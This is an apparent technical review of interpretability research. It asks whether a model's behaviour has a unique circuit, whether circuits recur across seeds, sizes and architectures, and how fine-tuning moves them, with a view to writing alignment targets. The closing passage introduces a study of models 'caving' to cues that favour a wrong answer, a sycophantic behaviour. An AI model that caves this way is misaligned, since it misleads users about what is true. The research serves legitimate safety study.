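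## Whether one behaviour in one model has a single circuit

An alignment target that refers to "the circuit" for a behaviour presupposes there is only one. Researchers searching a single model have often found several widely different circuits that pass the standard tests for the same behaviour.

### How researchers find a circuit

Automated circuit discovery treats a model as a set of connected components, usually attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. Each component connects to every later one that can receive its output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of these connections.

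The researcher chooses a task and collects prompts for it. A common task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Each prompt $x$ comes with a corrupted version $x_{corr}$, which changes or removes the information that determines the answer. The researcher then patches each connection and records the effect. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of a connection $e$ as

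$$S(e,x,x_{corr}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{corr})) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the signal the connection carries on prompt $x$, and $Y$ measures the output, for example by how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John". If that preference is 4 normally and 1 after patching, the score is −3.

The researcher averages the scores over all prompts and keeps the strongest connections. According to Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, the usual choice is the smallest set that reaches a *faithfulness* of at least 0.8 on new prompts. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

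$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(G)$ is the full model's preference for the right answer, $m(C)$ is the preference when only the circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the preference when no part of the model does. Many researchers also remove the circuit from the full model to check that performance collapses.

Exact scoring requires running the model separately for every connection and prompt, so most researchers estimate the scores from gradients. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared two such estimators. The choice of estimator changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The paper measured the *overlap* of two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits that the two estimators found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits that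 one estimator found for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

The circuit found also depends on many other choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists the search objective, the kind of ablation, the source of the corrupted values, the metric, the size cut-off, the wording and sample of prompts, and the size of the parts. In one model on one task, circuits found under different published settings varied less than random circuits of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), so they do carry information, but what the circuits did was almost uncorrelated across settings.

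Better estimates of the scores would not remove all of this variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard computed exact scores for GPT-2 small and found that a connection's effect varied greatly between prompts, even within a single task.

### Counting every explanation in small networks

In a very small network, researchers can test every possible circuit instead of searching for one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Of all the possible sub-networks, 85 gave the right answer every time when run on their own.

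They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For example, a network could compute XOR as "$a$ or $b$, but not both" or as "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$". Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed, with a combined total of 159 perfect matches, so even a strict intervention test couldn't determine which algorithm the network ran.

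As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. Language models learn far more tasks, which might limit the number of explanations, but they are also far larger.

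These totals overstate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit produces another working circuit. With only two binary inputs, there are also few tests that could rule out a wrong explanation. Still, counting near-duplicates doesn't explain why two different algorithms both succeeded.

Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Uniqueness matters more for a target that specifies *how* a model must reach its answer, because the same network could meet the target under one valid explanation and fail it under another.

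### Several circuits in one language model

Nobody can test every circuit in a pretrained language model, but researchers can search for circuits that differ as much as possible. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 repeatedly, penalising each new search for reusing connections from earlier circuits. On the "Mary and John" task, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt when the signals on all other connections were set to zero. Across 20 searches, the circuits had 929 connections on average, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them, compared with 20 without the penalty.

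The researchers also found a circuit of just three connections that was 86.7% accurate on its own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Someone testing one connection at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The circuits varied partly because little was required of them. In a related experiment with another search method, the researchers compared a loss based only on the task with one that required the circuit to reproduce the model's whole output distribution. The stricter loss raised the lowest overlap between runs from 0.064 to 0.340, so the circuits still differed a lot, but much less than the main result suggests.

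Chen and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions, that different circuits for the same task exist. A large model has so many connections that different subsets can add up to nearly the same output, and small differences don't change the model's answer if it scores well above the alternatives. This explains why working circuits are easy to find, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate mechanism the model uses in normal operation.

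### Testing every subset of 12 neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of a group of neurons is needed to change a model's answer. It starts from an example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz looked for a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, using questions that take two steps. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar.

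For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from a prompt that asked only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen, 10 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

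Two subsets with no neurons in common could often each flip the answer. Among the questions that the full group flipped, this happened in 3 of 10 for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. It was more common when the model was less confident. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits (the raw scores behind the model's probabilities), and in 4 of the 13 cases where it led by more.

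The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a model only slightly prefers "Scar", several small groups of neurons can each be enough to reverse that preference. The different subsets may therefore be parts of one combined effect rather than separate circuits.

The groups were also specific to particular questions. When the same question was rephrased, the subsets kept almost the same order of strength. On other two-step questions, patching the same neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by a median of only 9% to 18%, and a reduction of more than 100% is needed to flip the answer. These neurons are therefore not a general circuit for two-step reasoning.

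The study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and no model larger than 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results. The counts cover only the 12 selected neurons at the last token of the prompt, so the study may have missed other routes.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Researchers who average scores over many prompts assume that the model handles them all the same way. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, keeping each task's rule but changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words. For example, one variant of the "Mary and John" task had three people instead of two. The team found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then tested whether it also worked on other variants of the same task.

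| Result | Pairs of variants | Median overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Each circuit works on the other variant | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one circuit works on the other variant | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither circuit works on the other variant | 7 | 0.45 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. Overlap barely distinguished those pairs from pairs where only one circuit transferred, so measuring overlap is a poor substitute for running the circuit on the other variant.

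The clearest example is a task in which the prompt lists objects and their boxes, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A target that names "the circuit for looking up an object" would therefore refer to different circuits depending on which positions the researcher tested.

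A single circuit can also contain two mechanisms. When the researchers mixed addition prompts with the box prompts, the resulting circuit for Llama had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits found for each task separately almost completely failed on the other task's prompts. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections came from one or both of these separate circuits, so the procedure had merged two circuits into one, and this was not detectable from the high faithfulness scores.

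### The size of the parts

The kind of parts researchers count also affects whether a task appears to have a stable circuit. Li and Subramani compared circuits made of heads and whole neuron blocks with circuits made of single neurons, on six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of parts. They defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half of the prompts.

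| | Heads and neuron blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

The larger parts recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because the model uses them for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of these were neuron blocks. Single neurons are much more specific to a task, but few recur across its prompts. This is consistent with Yavuz's finding that groups of neurons had little effect on other questions of the same type. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like single neurons, so they did not solve the problem.

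A requirement stated in terms of heads and blocks could therefore be easy to recheck on new prompts but give little information about the task. Stating it in terms of neurons could make it specific but limit it to a few prompts.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues that different circuits can each capture part of the same computation, so the studies so far may not show that models often have many mechanisms for one behaviour. In the paper's task, the model sees a sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to copy the next word. The rule was the same in all five conditions, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixed control set. Three extractions per condition in each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

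The circuits looked specialised when judged by their connections. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words had more connections. But repeated extractions from the same band also varied a great deal. In Pythia-1.4B, as few as 21% of the connections appeared in all three extractions.

Tests found almost no functional specialisation by band. Adding the connections found for only one band to the core shared by all conditions improved performance on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as it did on that band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped hidden states between prompts from different bands. In the same four models, the output followed the inserted state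 at least 94% of the time.

To check that their test could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. Depending on a cue, the model had to either copy from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the two rules depended on different components. In these models, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

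A coarse test can hide such differences. Many researchers test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. A very incomplete circuit can then look almost perfect. In Pythia-1.4B, keeping all these connections raised the accuracy of the shared core by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones.

These results don't contradict those of Rai and colleagues, because word frequency is a much milder change than adding a third person or asking about a different position. But they do show that an overlap of 0.45 between variants is weak evidence of different mechanisms by itself, since repeated extractions from one band in Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.39 on average. The failure of circuits on each other's prompts is much better evidence. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether the model has several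 independent pathways or the search selects different parts of one redundant pathway.

Circuits that share components can still work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) for evidence that the same attention head can carry different signals under different prompt templates while keeping its general role.

### What a target has to specify

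The requirement that the circuit for the Sydney question include a comparison with the stored capital is ambiguous. It could mean that *some* circuit that passes the tests includes the comparison, or that *every* such circuit does. The first reading is too weak, because a model could meet it and still normally answer by another route. The second can't be checked in a large model, and a single odd circuit found by an optimiser would violate it.

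A better requirement is that changing the result of the comparison in the full model must change the answer. The requirement must also specify which kinds of prompts it covers, including negated claims and unusual phrasings, and the model must pass on each kind separately, because an average could hide a second mechanism that handles only some kinds.

A target also has to specify the intervention used to test it. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 activations with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. A target tested only by zeroing could pass because of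 neurons like these. For the Sydney claim, the replacement values should come from a matched prompt about Canberra.

An alignment target that names a circuit should also specify the size of the parts, the scoring method, the cut-off, and whether the test keeps whole components or only selected connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting the circuit at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the extractions. Repeated extractions also provide a baseline for comparing circuits between models, since two circuits extracted from the same model may differ considerably.

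Redundancy makes a null result harder to interpret. In GPT-2, removing one of the three connections had almost no effect because the model could still answer without it. If blocking one comparison step doesn't change the answer about Sydney, the model may not use the comparison, or it may make the same comparison elsewhere. A researcher has to change the information along every route that carries it before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

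## Whether circuits recur across seeds, sizes and model families

Repeated searches of even one model can return different circuits, so most researchers who compare models look at the roles attention heads play, such as copying a name, instead of lists of connections. They have most closely studied two circuits, one that continues a repeated pattern and one that picks the right name to end a sentence.

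### How the two circuits work

*Induction heads* continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story mentions "Dr Okafor" and the word "Dr" appears again a page later, an induction head raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. It depends on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's hidden state a record of the token just before it. The first "Okafor" therefore carries a record of "Dr". At the second "Dr", the induction head attends to the token with that record, which is "Okafor", and copies it to the output. The circuit also works on random pairs of tokens, because it only matches and copies.

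Kevin Wang and others traced the second circuit in GPT-2 small in 2022. It solves the "Mary and John" task, known as *indirect object identification*, in which the prompt ends with "John gave an apple to". The right answer is the name that appears only once, and the circuit finds it in three steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads register that the name has appeared before.
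2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the last token, "to", as a signal against John.
3. Name-mover heads copy a name from the sentence into the prediction. The signal steers their attention away from both mentions of John, so they copy "Mary".

The signal in the second step has two parts, one for the word to avoid and one for its position. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports that the best fit to the model's preference for the right name gives the position part a weight of 2.31 and the word part 0.99. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) lists two more types of head. Negative name movers lower the probability of "Mary", and backup name movers take over if a researcher removes the main name movers.

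### From GPT-2 to Pythia

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for the same circuit in GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found all three steps. They used *path patching*, a form of patching that passes the change only to chosen later components, so a researcher can test each link in the chain separately.

Negative name mover heads behaved differently in the two models. In GPT-2 small, they attend to all the names, which perhaps hedges against confident mistakes. The one active negative head in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and lowers the probability of "John". It contributed more to the right answer than any other head.

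GPT-2 medium reuses much of the circuit when a prompt lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 are the same in both tasks. The S-inhibition heads are also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and don't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to work as they do on names, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. A description such as "suppress the wrong candidates" therefore fits these heads better than one that mentions indirect objects.

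Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name circuit through training in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data, with 154 checkpoints each. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they measured how much of each step of the circuit the expected types of head performed. For the last step, for example, they divided the effect of the recognised heads on the answer by the effect of all heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they changed little after the circuit had formed.

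Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, one head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept performing the task. Larger models also tended to use more components for the same task.

The Pythia circuit differs slightly from the one in GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M does not use duplicate-token heads. Pythia models and GPT-2 small both have heads that lower the probability of words already in the text, but in Pythia these heads help by lowering "John", whereas in GPT-2 small they lower "Mary". GPT-2 medium is closer to Pythia than to GPT-2 small in this respect, so the difference does not simply follow model families.

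The evidence for a shared algorithm is good, but the tests were not strict. Tigges and colleagues used 70 prompts and counted a head as the expected type if it had only a modest score. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms than this task, which small models can solve.

### What should count as the same circuit

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott asks what we could infer about other models if we found that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M keep track of noun phrases. There is no reason to expect a retrained copy to use the same two heads. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond, and argues that induction heads correspond in most of these ways.

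| Criterion | What has to match | Do induction heads meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the circuit does | Yes, in models of various sizes |
| Development | When in training it appears | Yes |
| Position | Its layer, or its depth relative to the whole model | Roughly, by relative depth |
| Relations | Which other components it works with | Yes, it works with previous-token heads |
| Configuration | Where its weights lie in the space of possible weights | Not known |

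Trott considers only a match in function strictly necessary. The other matches make it more likely that two circuits really are alike, and they help researchers decide where to look.

To try out the criteria, Trott measured previous-token attention in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In nearly every case, it emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, though slightly earlier and more sharply in larger models. The location of the heads was less consistent than the timing. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, they appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and location varied even more across model sizes. Trott identified the heads only by where they attend, so the study does not establish that they have the same function.

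Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model from six random seeds on children's stories, some of which contained a code word that the model had to repeat later. All six models learned the task. In one of them, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In the other five, the main heads Xu identified were in the last three of the eight layers.

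An alignment target that identified the first model's heads by address would have given a confusing result in a second model. Removing the heads at the same four addresses in the second model reduced its accuracy from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing that model's own circuit. Xu concludes that both models use these heads. But the matching addresses are a coincidence, and Xu reports no control that removes four other first-layer heads from the second model, so removing any four might have had the same effect.

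The two models also differed on harder versions of the task, which had longer gaps and distracting words. The model that relied on the first layer reached 33% accuracy, and the other reached 66%. Two models aren't enough to show that the circuits caused this difference, but a test of ordinary behaviour would miss one like it.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads over many more training runs. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with up to 50 seeds each, and scored each head $h$ in model $m$ by how well its attention pattern could be matched in the others:

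$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_j \bar s_n(h,j).$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $j$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$, and $\bar s_n$ is the average cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns over a set of prompts. In one eight-layer configuration, the average score fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, the least stable layer was usually around the middle, which is about where the S-inhibition heads are in GPT-2 small.

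Some of this dip may come from the measure, which doesn't correct for chance. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble one another, so each has several possible matches, while heads in the middle are more distinct. The dip also depends on training. Using the optimiser AdamW instead of Adam made heads in deeper models more stable, with almost no change in performance.

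The researchers found hidden states more stable than attention heads, which would favour alignment targets defined in terms of representations. The comparison is weak because they measured heads with cosine similarity and hidden states with CKA. The two scales are not equivalent, and even untrained networks can score high on CKA.

### Tests in newer open models

Xu looked for induction heads in three models with about a billion active parameters, using 2,000 sequences of random tokens that each contained a repeated pattern. Xu selected heads that attend strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence and removed them together. The training sets in the table, DCLM and the Pile, are large collections of text.

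| Model | Training data | Accuracy before | Heads removed | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 4.05% | 6 | 0.05% |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 1.00% | 2 | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B (mixture of experts) | DCLM | 4.80% | 4 | 0% |

Removing each model's eight or nine strongest previous-token heads also cut accuracy to 0.3% or less. One type of head therefore also seems to depend on the other in each model, although the number of heads differs.

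However, the starting accuracies are very low. For OLMo, 1% is only 20 correct sequences. The controls for Pythia were also erratic. Removing eleven random heads from the relevant layers left accuracy between 0.65% and 36.05% across nine draws, so some random removals raised accuracy to many times its starting value. The evidence for OLMoE is stronger, because Xu repeated the test on ordinary web text. Removing OLMoE's four induction heads reduced accuracy on repeated words 7.5 times as much as removing random heads from the same layers.

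Induction heads also appear in models from four other developers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found them in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. All four also had heads that identify which of several hidden contexts produced the current stretch of a sequence. Ablations showed that the induction heads depend on these context-matching heads to learn the sequence.

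The name circuit varies more. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), a companion paper by Xu, removed one type of head at a time from the same three models at the billion-parameter scale. The most important type was the previous-token head in Pythia, the S-inhibition head in OLMo and the name mover in OLMoE. The paper also tested three other tasks, such as continuing a sequence. No two of the twelve combinations of task and model shared both the same most important head type and the same effect size.

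The three models may still use the same algorithm, because all three types of head can belong to one chain. Previous-token heads feed the induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. Removing a type of head does little damage if it has backups, so the type whose removal does the most damage may be the one with the fewest backups. This would reconcile the Pythia result with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found the three-step algorithm throughout the Pythia family. But an alignment target meant to apply to all three models can't require a particular type of head to have the largest effect.

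Relations between whole circuits may be more stable across models than the circuits' parts. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026), circuits for arithmetic overlapped little with circuits for grammar and did poorly on grammatical tasks. The tasks grouped together in generally similar ways across five models, including Llama-3.1-8B.

### A model without attention heads

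All the models so far are transformers. The Mamba architecture has no attention heads. It processes text in order and updates a fixed-size state at every token, and later tokens use that state to get information about earlier ones. Before each update, a short *convolution* mixes the current token with the three before it.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M in *Towards Universality*. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models and ran the same million tokens through both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all Mamba layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it. They repeated the search with a Pythia model trained from another seed, and with a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model.

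| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders on the same model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.73 |
| Mamba | 0.68 |
| Random features | Below 0.20 |

Changing the seed alone lowers the average by 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by another 0.04, so much of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba is present even between two seeds of the same model. The true effect of the architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidates for the best match, which can raise the average.

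Match quality varied by type of feature, which the averages don't show. Features that respond to a single token matched best, while more complex ones often shared a theme but were activated most by different examples. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so the match for a feature in layer 5 of Pythia's 12 was usually around layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

Wang and colleagues then used path patching to find out how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. In the "Dr Okafor" example, they would replace Mamba's internal state just before the second "Dr" with the state from a text in which another name followed the first "Dr". Doing this in layer 17 reduced the score of "Okafor" more than doing it in any other layer. The crucial information had entered that layer's state at the token *after* "Okafor", where the convolution had combined "Dr" with "Okafor".

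The convolution thus does the job of the previous-token head, and the state keeps the pair until the model uses it. A transformer links the two words at "Okafor" itself, while Mamba links them one token later. The architecture doesn't require this delay, and the researchers don't know why it occurs. They saw the same delay in an early look at the "Mary and John" task. They compared the circuits only qualitatively, so there is no score for how similar they are.

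A requirement that the model store each word with its predecessor and retrieve it by matching would apply to both transformers and Mamba, whereas a requirement about previous-token heads would be meaningless for Mamba. The test would still need adjusting. A transformer makes the link at "Okafor", but someone who patched only the input to Mamba's layer-17 state at that position would find little effect and might wrongly conclude that the mechanism is missing.

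### Shared data, shared architecture or shared task

Induction recurs more reliably than anything else in these studies. Its function and its dependence on a record of the previous token recur, while the number and location of the attention heads vary.

Shared data could explain some of the agreement. The Pythia models and Mamba-130M were all trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models learn skills in order of how often the training text requires them. If so, models trained on the same text would learn them at similar times. But induction heads don't require a particular dataset. Xu found them in models trained on the Pile, DCLM and FineWeb. In all three of the billion-parameter models, they formed within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

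Xu's six small models had the same architecture and training data but used different attention heads, so sharing both doesn't guarantee the same components. The Mamba result shows that induction doesn't require attention.

The most likely explanation is the task itself. Trott points out that induction is defined over tokens, the units a language model predicts, rather than over a human concept. Text repeats itself, so copying earlier patterns improves the predictions of almost any language model. There are also few ways to copy them, because a model can't predict that "Okafor" will follow "Dr" again without some record of the first time. The studies here tested only models trained on text, so they can't separate the effect of the task from that of human language in general.

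A circuit that bases answers on truth has no comparable guarantee of recurring. Training text contains many false statements, and a model can often predict the next word from what a speaker would probably say, whether or not it is true. If training rewards both methods equally, which one a model learns may depend on the seed, as the choice of heads did in Xu's small models. Finding induction heads in every new model is therefore weak evidence that a truth mechanism found in one model will exist in the next.

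## What further training does to a circuit

Fine-tuning keeps every component in the same place in the network but can change what it does, so a circuit traced before fine-tuning may work differently afterward. This matters for nearly every deployed model, because developers usually post-train the same pretrained weights in several rounds. Some researchers report that circuits change within a single pass through new data, while others report that a circuit from pretraining survives the whole process.

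### How far circuits move

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B during supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. The tasks included arithmetic, judging the sentiment of a sentence, and choosing the right pronoun for a name. In most runs the training data also included science questions, so that the model would keep its other abilities.

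The parts of these circuits were single weight matrices, such as the one that computes an attention head's queries. For each connection from matrix $i$ to matrix $j$, the researchers measured an effect $I_{ij}$, the change in the model's output scores when they patched that connection. The *circuit distance* between the original weights $\theta$ and the fine-tuned weights $\theta'$ is

$$CD = \sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\theta}-I_{ij}^{\theta'}\right|,$$

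which they rescaled so that tasks could be compared. The table shows the distances in Mistral-7B, in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Task | Attention | Feed-forward (neuron) blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| Factual questions (FEVER) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| Factual questions (zsRE) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Attention changed two to three times as much as the feed-forward blocks, and both changed more on the two skills than on factual recall. Chen and colleagues suggest that facts are harder to change because the feed-forward blocks that store them have far more parameters.

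Fine-tuning moved circuits even when the model had already mastered the task. For three tasks, the researchers kept only the questions that Mistral already answered correctly, and fine-tuned it on those together with the science questions. The sentiment circuit moved a distance of 1.05 in attention and 0.74 in the feed-forward blocks, compared with 1.67 and 0.67 for arithmetic, which the model had not mastered. Unlike these two, the pronoun circuit moved slightly more in the feed-forward blocks (0.89) than in attention (0.80). Accuracy on the mastered questions fell by 3 to 7 points.

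The formula can't distinguish a circuit that moves from one that gets stronger. Suppose a circuit has three possible connections.

| | Connection 1 | Connection 2 | Connection 3 | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original effects | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Every effect doubles | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Work shifts to connection 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Both changes have a distance of 4, but only the one in the last row is migration in the ordinary sense. The formula also adds up connections, and a model has far more attention matrices than feed-forward ones, which could explain part of the gap between the two columns of results. This problem doesn't affect the difference between skills and facts within each column.

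Another of the team's experiments is better evidence of movement because it doesn't use the distance. Some developers try to protect a model's other abilities by finding the circuit for a task, freezing everything else, and training only the circuit. Chen and colleagues did this for arithmetic with a circuit of 800 matrices, and found no substantial advantage over training 800 matrices chosen at random. When they repeated the experiment with the circuit found *after* ordinary fine-tuning, the model did better on both arithmetic and the science questions. The later circuit therefore contained information about where the learning happens that the earlier one lacked.

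They expected old circuits to be more useful for factual tasks, where circuits change less. When they trained Mistral to forget hazardous biology, choosing the matrices by circuit instead of at random improved forgetting by 2.0 percentage points and accuracy on the science questions by 1.6. When they trained it to forget how to continue repeated patterns, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. The larger gains on the factual task fit their explanation, but the differences are small.

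The movement may be partly predictable. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start with a brief trial run on 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate, which changes the weights by a small amount $\Delta\theta$. Let $E(a)$ be the effect of component $a$ before training, and $S$ the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights. If full fine-tuning goes about $K$ times as far in the same direction, then

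$$E_{\text{after}}(a)\approx E(a)+\tfrac12\left[S(\theta)+S(\theta+K\Delta\theta)\right]\cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

Nobody knows the right $K$ in advance, so the method averages over ten values. Components chosen this way guided the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B better than components chosen by existing methods, and the approach also worked in models with 13 and 30 billion parameters. According to the paper, a forecast is most needed for a task the model can't yet do, because there is no working circuit to find before training.

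### Turnover during pretraining

Developers also update a model's knowledge by continuing to pretrain it on new text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2026) studied this using about 9,000 recently revised Wikipedia pages. The researchers tracked the circuit in Llama-3.2-1B that completes sentences such as "The name of the current head of state of France is". They defined the circuit as the 50,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. After the first of ten passes through the pages, most of the original connections had dropped out of the circuit, and its overlap with the original circuit kept falling.

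The model's knowledge was unstable too, and it often forgot facts it had learned in an earlier pass. In a longer run on 100 pages, factual recall peaked at about 38% within five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%, even though the model had become better at predicting the text. The turnover therefore happened while the model's behaviour was also changing.

This seems to contradict the finding that factual circuits change least. But Mousavi and colleagues updated only the query and value matrices in attention, so the model could not store new facts by changing its feed-forward weights. Their fixed cut-off can also exaggerate turnover, because a connection that falls from rank 49,990 to 50,010 counts as lost even if its effect has barely changed. They studied one small model with one sentence template, so the result may not hold for factual knowledge in general.

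A late change in training data can also alter how much a model depends on a circuit. Li and Subramani extracted the "Mary and John" circuit at ten points during the training of OLMo-2-1B. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, their measure of how much the model depended on the circuit was between 50% and 70%. After a final stage on about 51 billion tokens of curated text, compared with roughly 4 trillion tokens before it, the measure was between 9% and 13%. The model may have gained other routes to the answer, or the scores may have stopped picking out the right parts.

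### A circuit that alignment training did not build

The best evidence that a circuit can persist concerns a failure much like the one in the Sydney example. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions and added a *cue*, a hint that favors a wrong option without giving evidence for it, such as a user saying "I think the answer is B." They call it *caving* when a model answers correctly without the cue but picks the wrong option with it. The other three kinds of cue were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the wrong label.

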